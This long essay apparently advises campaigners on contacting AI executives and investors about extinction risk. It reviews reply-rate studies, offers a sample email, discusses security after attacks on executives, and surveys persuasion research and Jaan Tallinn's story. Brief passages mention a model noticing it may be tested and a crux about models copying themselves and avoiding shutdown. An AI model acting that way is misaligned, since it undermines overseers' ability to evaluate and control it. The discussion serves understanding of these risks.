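Human rights groups have sent venture firms requests that are closer to a warning about extinction. Amnesty International's *Risky Business* (2021) looked for evidence that 53 venture firms and accelerators (programmes that fund and coach very young companies) checked their investments for human rights risks. The researchers also wrote to the firms to ask, and only six responded, according to Amnesty. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Company Response* lists four firms that responded to the finished report and 41 that did not, including ICONIQ Capital and Menlo Ventures, which now hold large stakes in Anthropic.

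The two organisations then worked together on generative AI for Amnesty International's *Silicon Shadows* (2023). They chose the ten largest venture firms with an investment in the field and two accelerators. Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital and Founders Fund were among them. On 23 May 2023 the researchers wrote to the general counsel or another senior partner at each firm. On 9 November they wrote again with their findings and asked for comments. None of the twelve answered either letter.

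Twelve firms is a small sample. If each had independently had a 22% chance of answering, there would have been about a 5% chance that none of them answered (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The result therefore rules out a high reply rate but not a modest one.

Amnesty is one of the world's best-known campaigning organisations, but its name was not enough to secure replies. The firms could expect anything they wrote to appear in a critical report, and their lawyers probably advised them to say nothing. A campaigner who asks a fund to justify its stake in a frontier developer is in much the same position, and should expect results closer to Amnesty's than to the student founders'.

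### Inboxes at the frontier developers

No comparable experiment exists for the staff of frontier AI developers, but *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff* gives an idea of how many other emails a message competes with. Employees told its author in 2026 that they each received up to 20 cold emails a week from charities and wealth managers. They believed that senders were scraping their addresses from the web or guessing them from the usual format of company addresses.

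The author advises against cold pitches partly because they make the sender look like someone who ignores boundaries, and because getting too many of them makes donors defensive towards everyone.

This author gains when donors choose causes through advisers instead of from unsolicited pitches, because they advise donors at frontier developers, manage a global health fund and recommend their own advisory firm alongside others. They don't report how many pitches were sent or answered, and "up to 20" is a maximum, not an average. But the advice fits the survey of venture investors, and the author admits to leaving pitches unread even though their full-time job is to assess them.

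### Two attempts on AI risk

In 2011 Alexander Kruel, a German blogger, began emailing AI researchers a short list of questions about the dangers of their field. He asked when they expected AI to match human abilities and how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction. More than a dozen researchers replied, and Kruel published their answers on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk. One of them was Shane Legg, who had co-founded the AI company DeepMind the year before. Legg ranked AI as the greatest danger of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He had already worried about it for years, and Kruel's email got him to say so on the record.

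Kruel does not seem to have published how many people he wrote to, so nobody can work out a reply rate. His questions were easy to answer, however, because they concerned the recipients' own subject, took a few lines and did not ask anyone to give anything up. Academics are also used to answering questions from strangers.

One reader objected that most of the respondents worked on narrow AI, which does a single task, and had no special authority on general AI, so their answers should not change anyone's estimate of the danger much. Kruel replied that his emails also informed the recipients, who might think twice if they noticed something dramatic in their own work.

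*Letter to Heads of AI labs*, which appeared online in October 2025, asked for far more. It urges 14 people, including Elon Musk, Altman, Hassabis, Legg and seven founders of Anthropic, to shut down their labs voluntarily. The argument rests on the author's own guesses about what will happen by 2030. These are a 25% chance of superintelligence and a 30% chance that it then causes extinction, or 7.5% overall. The author puts the chance that the recipient wins the race and becomes permanent dictator of the world at 3.3% (25% × 40% × 33%). Because extinction is the more likely of the two outcomes, the author would refuse the gamble.

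A reader pointed out that quitting reduces the recipient's chance of ruling the world from 3.3% to zero, but the letter contains no explanation of how it reduces the chance of extinction. If rivals carried on and the risk of extinction fell only from 7.5% to 7% (an invented figure), the recipient would give up a 3.3% chance of ruling the world to reduce that risk by half a percentage point. That could still be a good trade for someone who thinks extinction is far worse than missing out on power, but the letter would need to include an argument for it.

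None of the 14 appears to have answered publicly. The letter's tone cannot have helped. The author suggests the recipients may want to become dictators, compares the possible death toll with the Holocaust, and says the people around them are probably a terrible guide. The author also wants the labs "forcibly" shut down and describes the letter as a last attempt at persuasion. This may well have meant closure by law, but a security guard reading it from a stranger could not be sure. An open letter to 14 people also gives each of them an excuse to leave the reply to someone else.

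### How to approach someone

How a message reaches the recipient probably matters more than its wording. A sender should first look for someone who knows the recipient, such as a former colleague, a fellow graduate or a founder the investor has backed. That person only has to forward the message, not argue the case, so the sender should write one that makes sense without knowledge of any earlier conversation.

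If no such person exists, the sender should use a work address that the recipient or their employer has published. General contact addresses tend to receive a lot of mail, and a guessed address can make people wary. In Gornall and Strebulaev's experiment, 469 investors asked how the founder had found their address or knew them, though many of them were also interested. The venture investors with the most board seats were as likely as the others to show interest, but more often had a colleague reply. A sender can therefore write to a more junior colleague who screens messages for a partner.

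Shorter messages seem to get more answers. In *Writing for Busy Readers* (2023), Todd Rogers and Jessica Lasky-Fink describe emailing about 7,000 American school board members, asking them to fill in a survey. A 127-word version got responses from 2.7% of its recipients, and a 49-word version from 4.8%. Fund managers are not school board members, but both get more email than they can read. A stranger writing about extinction needs a little more than 49 words to seem credible, but hardly more than the 150 in the sample pitch.

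Recipients also want to know who is writing. Several investors in the experiment were suspicious because they could not find the founders online, and 33 suspected spam or fraud. A real sender can avoid this suspicion by giving their full name and linking to a page that confirms their job. Senders without relevant expertise should not pretend to have it. For example, a teacher whose pension fund invests in the venture firm has a better claim to an answer than a self-appointed AI expert.

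The message should make one request that the recipient can agree to by replying "yes". The pitches offered to send more material, and asking for it was by far the most common way recipients showed interest. A call takes more of the recipient's time, so the sender should usually wait until the next message to suggest one.

In the experiment, 72% of replies came within a day, so a recipient who hasn't answered after a week has probably decided not to reply, forgotten, or never received the email. One follow-up can help in the last two cases. The investors received an average of 2.8 emails each, and 14% answered at least one, about twice the reply rate for a single email. But those emails were new pitches from new senders, so a reminder would raise the reply rate less. The follow-up should be in the same email thread and include something new, such as a recent test result. The sender should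 not write again after that follow-up or after any refusal.

### A sample message

The invented message below is to a partner at a venture firm that has invested in a young AI company and will probably invest in its next funding round. The sender has no one to introduce them.

> **Subject:** A safety question for [company]'s next round
>
> Dear [name],
>
> I tested railway signalling software for eleven years (my profile is at [link]). In your interview with [outlet] last month, you said that investors should ask AI founders harder questions. Here is one.
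>
> The founders of [company] have said that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Which test result would make them stop training a model, and who outside the company would check it?
>
> I have written a page on how an investor could put this into a funding agreement. May I send it to you?
>
> I am not raising money or selling anything. I found your address on your firm's website, and I will write once more at most.
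>
> [Full name, town, telephone number]

The subject line accurately gives the email's topic and when it matters. "Urgent" would look like spam, and a line about the recipient's death would look like a threat. The first sentence gives the sender's one relevant qualification, which the reader can check. The mention of the interview shows why the sender chose this person, and the sender has to have watched or read it.

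The message relies on the founders' own statements, so the investor does not have to take a stranger's word for anything. If the founders have made no such statements, the sender needs another opening. The message does not try to prove that AI is dangerous, because a hundred words would not convince a sceptic and the objections that recipients raise need a longer answer. The investor could put the question about test results to the founders without sounding like a campaigner.

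The investor only has to decide whether to receive one more page. The sender needs to have that page ready before emailing, because an investor who says yes may lose interest within a day. The last lines of the email address the suspicions that the sender wants money, bought the address from a data broker or will keep writing for months. The email has no attachment and no tracking image, a hidden picture that shows the sender when someone opens a message. Gornall and Strebulaev stopped using tracking images because spam filters blocked emails with them more often.

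A message to a director or chief executive could follow the same pattern, replacing the page about funding agreements with a question about the company's own tests or its terms for a pause.

### Mass mailing and later senders

Sending everyone the same message is risky. The more emails a campaign sends from the same addresses, the more of them end up in spam folders. By the end of the experiment, a monitoring tool estimated that only a quarter of the emails were reaching inboxes. Recipients also talk to each other, and on the second-to-last day two venture investors started public Twitter threads about the suspicious emails.

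Personal touches help less if software can write them. A recipient who suspects that a language model wrote the praise for their latest interview has no reason to think the sender cares about their answer. Specific knowledge is harder to fake, and a sender can show it by asking about one clause in a company's published safety policy.

Mass mailing also harms people who write later. A campaigner who sends 5,000 careless emails loses little if nobody answers, but a recipient who has deleted several of them may delete the next message about extinction unread, however good it is. Volunteers who write separately can do the same damage without knowing it. They could keep a shared list of whom they have contacted and when, and who has asked them to stop. Gornall and Strebulaev took a similar precaution by sending each pitch to only one person at a given firm.

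### Threats, home visits and security

Executives have more reason to fear strangers than they did a year ago. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, police found a manifesto that advocated killing the chief executives of AI companies and their investors. Prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty. Two days after the attack, police detained two people on suspicion of firing a gun from a car near the house. Broadband Breakfast's *Opposition Toward OpenAI Brings Two Violent Attacks on CEO's Home* (2026) calls this a second attack, although police booked them only for negligent discharge of a firearm.

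On 15 April a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby carrying an envelope with a senior executive's name on it. He told a guard that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The encounter ended without violence or an arrest. The guard could not tell whether the man was giving a warning or making a threat, and a campaigner who arrives unannounced with a letter about human extinction creates the same problem.

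The companies have responded with more protection. The Wall Street Journal reports that some technology leaders now travel with armed guards. A security employee at Anthropic wrote online that his job had grown from protecting Amodei to covering the founders, other senior executives and their families. Anthropic also uses what it calls a "person-of-interest process" to track people whose behaviour raises concern. Of the technology companies in the S&P 500, 38.1% disclosed spending on executive protection in 2025, up from 26.8% in 2021. Liferaft, which sells threat monitoring to large companies, counted seven times as many online threats against AI executives and data centres in May 2026 as in late February, though the number fell somewhat in June. Liferaft has a commercial interest in such findings, but police records that the Journal saw also describe several threats against staff at Anthropic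 and OpenAI.

A message should contain nothing that a security team could mistake for a threat. It should not describe the recipient's death, mention their children, set a deadline or say this is their last chance. The sender should never visit or write to the recipient's home or contact their family, and should not hand-deliver a letter to their office. Someone who moves from email to text messages and then to the recipient's private accounts is also behaving like the people security teams track. Anyone who learns of a real threat against an executive should call the police.

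In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, it is a crime to contact someone repeatedly by phone or email with intent to annoy or harass them. One polite email and one follow-up fall far short of this, but a campaigner who keeps writing after a refusal comes closer to it.

Executives are still open to some criticism. After the petrol bomb attack, Altman wrote in a post that much of the criticism of his industry was sincere and valid, and that he welcomed good-faith debate. He also asked people to tone down their rhetoric and tactics.

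## What recipients already believe and whether argument moves them

Many recipients already have an opinion on whether AI could cause human extinction. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have warned of the danger, while the heads of several larger technology companies and some well-known venture investors consider it imaginary. An argument that interests one of these recipients would bore or annoy another.

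### Executives who accept the risk

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which says in one sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its preamble explains that people can find such worries hard to voice and that the statement should make this easier. Several co-founders of OpenAI and xAI also signed, as did Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a LessWrong announcement, noted that Meta's executives had not. The statement does not ask anyone to slow down, so a chief executive could sign it and carry on as before.

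Altman's tone on AI risk has changed several times. In February 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. A journalist who collected executives' remarks up to late 2024 for The Obsolete Newsletter found that he became more cheerful as OpenAI grew. Just before the board dismissed him in November 2023, he said he did not think everyone would go extinct, and the only drawback he named in a September 2024 essay was labour market upheaval. But in July 2025 he told a Federal Reserve conference that loss of control was one of three dangers that frightened him, though less than misuse. In February 2026 he said in New Delhi that the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI.

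Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% in September 2025. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warned at length about AI systems that escape control, but called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". By September he was asking the whole industry to slow down. Hassabis gives no figure, but in July 2025 he called the probability of catastrophe non-zero and probably non-negligible. Musk put the chance of annihilation at about 20% in February 2025. That July, when xAI launched a new model, he said that even if AI turned out badly he would like to be alive to see it.

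Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and is Hassabis's boss, said in 2023 that humanity might at some point lose control of AI. In June 2025 he called the underlying risk pretty high, but he trusted people to rally as the danger became obvious.

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign a stronger statement that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Max Tegmark, who heads the institute, has said that some executives privately wish they could slow down.

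### Executives and investors who reject it

The heads of the larger technology companies have mostly been calmer. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that rivals people at most mental tasks. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped in 2018 and said in late 2023 that AI was more likely to save people than to destroy them. He became co-chief executive of an AI company in 2025. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told The New Yorker in 2023 that AI only processes data and is no different from a microwave oven. In January 2026 he complained on a podcast that respected people had done a lot of damage with stories about the end of the world.

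Some of these companies have since shifted their positions a little. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and in April 2024 he said that nothing the field would build in the next year came close to posing an existential risk. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. At Microsoft, Mustafa Suleyman, who signed the 2023 statement while running another company, said in December 2025 that Microsoft would stop developing any system that threatened to escape its makers' control.

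Arguments about the size of the danger would also fail to move someone who accepts the danger and does not mind it. The Obsolete Newsletter cites several independent accounts that Google co-founder Larry Page regards superintelligent AI as the next step in evolution and has dismissed efforts to prevent human extinction as "speciesist".

The best-known opponent among venture investors is Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz owns shares in OpenAI. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he wrote that AI has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, goes further and calls deaths that could have been prevented without delays to AI a form of murder. In August 2025 his firm helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favour strict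 AI laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also backed the fund, so even leaders at the same developer do not all want the same AI policies.

Other investors object for different reasons. David Sacks, a venture investor who was then advising the White House, wrote in August 2025 that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong, because no single model had pulled far ahead of the others. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Founders Fund, warned in lectures that autumn that fear of catastrophe could lead people to accept a tyrannical world government. He might see a request for a global pause as a step towards such a government.

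Investors can also change their minds. In May 2025 the hedge fund manager Paul Tudor Jones, plainly shaken, called for action on CNBC after hearing four leading AI developers speak at a small private conference. He said all four had agreed that there was at least a 10% chance of AI killing half of humanity within twenty years. The warning that moved him came in person from people who build the models, at an event he had chosen to attend.

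Nobody appears to have polled venture investors about the risk of extinction from AI. People with strong views are the most likely to publish them, so the typical partner at a fund may not have thought about the risk much.

### The usual replies

Recipients who accept the danger often reply with the race argument. Amodei argued in his January essay that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. More proof that AI is dangerous will not change this reply, because the people who give it already believe that. Their reply depends on what rivals do, or on reliable information about what rivals would agree to, which an outsider seldom has. The best response is to grant the argument and ask for a conditional commitment, which does not require the company to stop alone.

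"Better us than them" is a stronger claim, that the company's presence at the frontier makes everyone safer. Suppose a careful company wins the race with probability *w*, that the chance of catastrophe is *q* if it wins, and that this chance is *s* if a rival does. While the company competes, the overall risk is

*R* = *w* × *q* + (1 − *w*) × *s*.

With invented values of 30% for *w*, 10% for *q* and 20% for *s*, the risk is 3% + 14% = 17%. If the company left and its rivals kept racing as hard as before, the risk would rise to 20%, so the company should stay. But a careful competitor also makes the others hurry. If its departure gave them enough time to cut their own risk to 15%, leaving would be safer. The disagreement in this example is therefore about whether leaving would lower the rivals' risk by more than three percentage points, to below 17%.

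Outsiders can also point out that several developers each claim to be more careful than the others, and at most one of them can be right. Huang mocked the idea in June 2025, when he said Amodei thought AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it. In principle, new information could weaken this reply, such as a comparison showing that a rival's safety tests are stricter.

Some recipients make the same reply about countries, citing competition with China. The investor Vinod Khosla has written that China is a far greater danger than a sentient AI that kills people. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, told a Harvard audience in November 2024 that a lead of even a few months could bring "a very, very profound advantage". He also said that the United States was falling behind, although six months earlier he had estimated that it was two or three years ahead. He was enthusiastic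 about the race under both estimates, so a letter correcting his view of who was leading would probably not have changed his advice.

The best answer is that a lead helps a country only if it can control what it builds. If no country can, people die whichever one gets there first. Chinese scientists know this too, and several at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 statement. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Schmidt himself co-wrote in March 2025, opposes a crash American programme because China might sabotage it. China's conduct would do the most to change this reply, but evidence that inspectors could verify a treaty would also help.

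Others reply that delay would let people die whom AI could have saved. This is a serious objection, because about 62 million people die each year and AI might prevent many of those deaths. In the most extreme case, AI would end all death on the day it arrived, and a year's delay would mean 62 million more deaths, or about 0.75% of the 8.3 billion people alive. Delay would still save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, even without counting future generations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has done much to make people worry about superintelligence, argued in 2026 that people now alive might rationally accept a high risk rather than wait for decades, though a shorter pause could be worthwhile if safety improved quickly during it. The case for delay therefore depends on how much safer a year of waiting would make AI. Research could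 answer that question, and the answer doesn't depend on a rival's behaviour.

The reply most open to new evidence is that safety work will succeed. Many of the 97 AI researchers whom Vael Gates interviewed in early 2022 expected engineers to solve the problem in the normal course of development, or to catch faults in testing before release. But if a model behaves well because it notices the test, good results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that one of its models often remarked that someone might be testing it. A sender could ask a confident reader which result would lower their confidence, and then watch for it.

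The last reply is plain disbelief. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts, mostly academics, whether they agreed with common objections taken from Gates's transcripts. The means below are on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The groups of safety researchers and industry staff each had fewer than twenty people.

| Statement | All experts who agreed | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, industry staff |
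|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.50 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.71 |

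Since 43% thought the risks overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth of the experts agreed with both statements. A sender can therefore ask for a precaution without first changing the sceptic's mind about the size of the risk. *Big bang, low bar* defends worried scientists against a *Nature* editorial that called such warnings fearmongering, arguing that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance of extinction has enough reason to want better tests.

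Some sceptics suspect the motives behind the warning. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that developers talk about future catastrophe to distract politicians from discrimination, deepfakes and other present harms. The Obsolete Newsletter makes a good objection, that the heads of most large technology companies would spread the same fear if it helped them, but they play it down. Zuckerberg reportedly met Musk in 2014 to ask him to stop warning about AI. But a reader of that article replied that Altman's record fits the suspicion quite well, because he stressed the danger while raising money and became more cheerful as profits approached. A stranger writing to a suspicious investor does better to cite Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who never joined a big technology company, than any chief executive.

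### Long arguments with informed sceptics

There is some evidence on how far argument can change such views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about the danger argued for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting contests, and two experts on the subject. The eleven worried participants were all experts suggested by staff at the project's funder and other effective altruists. Both groups read background papers, talked online and by video, and looked for cruxes, meaning events by 2030 that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

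At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median worried participant put it at 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because AI had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

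Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so the sceptics had understood the case. They gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, slightly more than the worried group did. But they expected the world to change slowly, and doubted that a chain of theoretical steps could predict the future. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force in the world, the median sceptic said 2450 and the median worried participant said 2045.

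The sceptics said demonstrations would sway them more than theory. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap. In the institute's example, a sceptic who starts at 1% and gives the finding a one-in-five chance would go up to 3.37% if it happened and down to 0.41% if it didn't. Another informative crux for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds. A fund manager might similarly pay more attention to one respected investor who had become worried than to many letters.

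The project had only 22 participants, so it could not show how the average executive would respond. It also took place more than three years ago, and AI has since become much more capable. But such a small result is still discouraging, because no cold email will get eighty hours of a recipient's attention.

Scholars behave similarly when they study their own disputes. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked researchers who had worked with an opponent whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

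### Interviews, readings and a public talk

Gates's interviews with researchers, reported in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, are more encouraging. (Alignment is the effort to make AI pursue what people intend.) Nearly all the researchers had submitted papers to a leading AI conference. In interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, Gates presented arguments for concern and discussed the objections. Five or six months later, Gates contacted 86 of them again, and 82 answered. In this follow-up, 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs and 15% said they had done something new at work as a result.

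The interviewees reported these effects themselves, and there was no comparison group. A lasting effect also may not mean greater worry. Still, the conversations apparently had a lasting effect on about half of the interviewees, whereas debate hardly changed the forecasters' probabilities. One likely reason is that only 41% of Gates's interviewees had heard of AI alignment before. Another is that forecasters had to state a probability, while an interviewee could truthfully report an effect after learning one new idea.

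Gates found that neither a researcher's expected date for AGI nor their sympathy for the arguments predicted whether the interview would have an effect months later. Gates also asked researchers during the interview whether they had changed their minds. Those who said yes were much more likely to report a lasting effect (a correlation of 0.49), and none of those who said no did anything new at work. A sender who gets as far as a call can ask the same question and use the answer to decide whether to continue.

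In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates says that people established in their careers have more settled worldviews and resist change more, so persuading them takes careful, individual dialogue. Most chief executives and senior partners fit that description.

Text alone has worked less well. Field randomly gave each expert one of four short readings. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the software engineer Bill Joy, whose essay deals mainly with other technologies. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warning with a vivid near-future scenario had about the same effect as the magazine article. Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, about 22 per text, so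 the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

Field suspects that ignorance explains much of the scepticism, because experts who knew terms such as "instrumental convergence" were more worried. (Instrumental convergence is the tendency of very different goals to require the same steps, such as staying switched on.) But the correlation between knowing this term and thinking the risks overstated was weak, at about −0.23. Worry could also have led experts to learn the terms, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

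A newer study suggests that the same event can raise newcomers' estimates of the risk but have little effect on informed people. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, the speaker, argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and the physicist Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after, 15 had heard only a little about the subject. Their average estimate of the risk rose by 12 percentage points, with nine people raising their estimate and none lowering it. Among those who had heard a great deal, the average rise was 3 points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

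The audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, and their median estimate was around 50% before it began, so they were not typical newcomers. Soares, the speaker, also co-authored the study. But self-selection does not easily explain why the effect was smaller in groups with greater familiarity, because all the groups started with similar estimates.

### Why ordinary readers are a poor guide

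Campaigners sometimes cite a much more encouraging figure from a pilot study by Noah Wilson, in which 52% of readers became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after one three-minute article. The article compared humanity to a young person who has inherited a company and must choose adults to run it without being able to judge them.

The 52% figure comes from one of four readings. Wilson recruited 100 Americans and gave each reading to 25 of them, five of whom were friends or relatives and twenty of whom came from a website that pays people to take surveys. The figure therefore represents 13 people, and with a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to 70%. Nobody read an unrelated article for comparison, and Wilson did not measure concern beforehand. Participants said afterwards how much the reading had changed them, and they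 could easily have guessed which answer the researcher hoped for. Wilson found no statistically significant difference between the four texts, although a story about gradually losing control had the highest average.

Even a larger and better study of the public would be a poor guide to investors and executives. Participants are paid to read the whole article, while a fund manager can delete an email after one line. The argument may be new to participants, but Altman has been making it since 2015 and knows the replies. Participants also give up nothing by agreeing, whereas someone with a large stake in OpenAI who agreed would have to decide whether to keep it.

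Greater concern need not lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested whether AI models could change the opinions of 14,779 people or get them to sign real petitions and donate money. The models succeeded at both, but success at changing opinions did not correlate with success at prompting action. Supplying information changed opinions, but there was no evidence that it drove the actions. Eight strategies aimed at action all did better than the most effective strategy for changing opinions. The study involved ordinary people and ordinary political causes, but the finding supports sending a specific request instead of a fuller explanation of the danger.

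### People with money at stake

People's wishes can influence what they conclude from evidence, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. No experiment seems to have tested this on investors' beliefs about extinction, but several have used money to test it.

In 1995 Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the same case file about a motorcycle accident and asked them to play the two sides in the lawsuit and try to settle it. When the students learned which side they were on before reading the file, 28% of the pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. The students who already knew their side had evidently read the file in its favour. Guy Mayraz found something similar in 2011 when he asked people to forecast wheat prices. Those who would gain from a high price predicted higher prices than those who would gain from a low one,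 even though they were also paid for accuracy.

An investor who calls the danger from AI overblown probably believes it. Managers in the mortgage securities business seem to have believed in what they sold before the crash of 2008, even with their own savings at risk. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) examined the homes these managers bought and sold for themselves. If they had secretly known that a crash was coming, they would have sold or at least stopped buying. Instead they bought more eagerly than comparable professionals who had nothing to do with housing.

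Amodei and Musk both acknowledge the risk, though they would lose a great deal of money if AI development stopped. Among people like them, motivated reasoning is less likely to affect whether they admit the danger than whether they believe that their own company is the careful one or that safety work will be finished in time. These beliefs let a person take the danger seriously and keep building, and they are easily swayed by wishful thinking because they are hard to check.

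Defending a position can strengthen belief in it. *Deliberation and confidence change* cites experiments by Peter Schwardmann and colleagues at debating competitions, where speakers who were randomly assigned a side came to believe more strongly in it. An executive who has explained many times why the company must stay in the race has had a lot of practice defending that position, and asking for a justification in a letter prompts them to defend it again. The question about test results in the sample message instead prompts the reader to work out a limit.

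The lawsuit experiment also suggests that timing matters. An investor who hears the argument before buying shares can judge it more freely than one who already owns them. A partner at a fund that has never invested in a frontier developer, or a pension trustee with a tiny indirect holding, may be easier to persuade than the people most senders prioritize. But these recipients also have less power over what the companies do.

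## Cases in which persuading one person changed an AI company

Several rich or powerful people have come to fear advanced AI and then funded, founded or left an AI company. These cases are the best evidence that persuading one person can matter, but none of the best-known cases began with an unsolicited warning from a stranger.

| Who changed course | How it began | What the person then did |
|---|---|---|
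| Jaan Tallinn | He read a stranger's essays and emailed their author | Paid for safety work and bought shares in DeepMind and Anthropic |
| Peter Thiel | Demis Hassabis approached him at a party | Invested in DeepMind |
| Elon Musk | Hassabis warned him in person, and Sam Altman later proposed a new laboratory | Co-founded OpenAI |
| Dario Amodei and colleagues | They disagreed with OpenAI's leaders while working there | Founded Anthropic |
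| Geoffrey Hinton | New models worked better than he had expected | Left Google to speak freely |
| Yoshua Bengio | New models worked better than he had expected | Campaigned for caution and started a non-profit laboratory |

### How Jaan Tallinn came to worry

Around 2008, Tallinn was still at Skype and looking for something new to do when he came across the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who warned that AI smarter than people could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He published the essays in no clear order on a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and they had long comment threads. Tallinn told Manifold that there were about a thousand essays and that he wrote his own software to make them easier to read.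 He sent Yudkowsky a cold email after finding that Yudkowsky could write faster than he could read.

A cold email played a part in the best-known conversion, that of Jaan Tallinn, who sent it himself. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* quotes the message, in which Tallinn introduced himself as one of Skype's founding engineers and agreed that preparing for AI to surpass human intelligence was "one of the top tasks for humanity".

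In March 2009 the two men talked for four hours at a restaurant near San Francisco airport. Tallinn had already accepted the main claim in his email, although Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023) describes him as a sceptic until this meeting. The conversation probably did more to move him to act than to persuade him. Afterwards he wrote the institute a cheque for $5,000.

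Tallinn was convinced by the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps to build a better one. In a conversation published by Effective Altruism (2018), he said he had checked such arguments for bugs, as a programmer checks code, and they had seemed solid. He told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that Yudkowsky's institute had first brought the problem to his attention, and that the AI developers he had talked to did not necessarily know about it. A letter could therefore have told those developers something new.

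Kahn (2020) writes in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* that Tallinn first became worried because of his investment in DeepMind. That order cannot be right, because Tallinn wrote to Yudkowsky before DeepMind existed. The order matters because Tallinn considered the argument before he owned any shares it could threaten.

He has since been an effective messenger himself. The philosopher Huw Price, with whom he founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, had heard the arguments many times without taking them seriously. Price wrote in The New York Times that he changed his mind because someone with a reputation for practical work in software believed the arguments. If Price was typical, a stranger may be less persuasive than a respected person making the same argument.

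Yudkowsky wrote for a general audience, not for Tallinn in particular, and Tallinn happened to be a reader who was wealthy and had little to do. By the time they met, Tallinn had spent far longer on the subject than any recipient of a cold email would. But this method took years of writing, and Yudkowsky could not have known who would respond.

### Tallinn's investments

Tallinn told Semafor that his strategy was to "displace money that doesn't care". If investors were going to fund AI companies anyway, he wanted some of the shares held by someone who feared the result and could press for caution.

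Tallinn's fund joined DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. Accounts of DeepMind's early years sometimes name him and Peter Thiel together as its funders, but Tallinn has corrected this, as he did not take part in the first round. He was also a DeepMind director for a time, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's profile *Jaan Tallinn*. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million, so his fund's 1% was worth roughly $5 million. The sale ended any influence the stake had given him.

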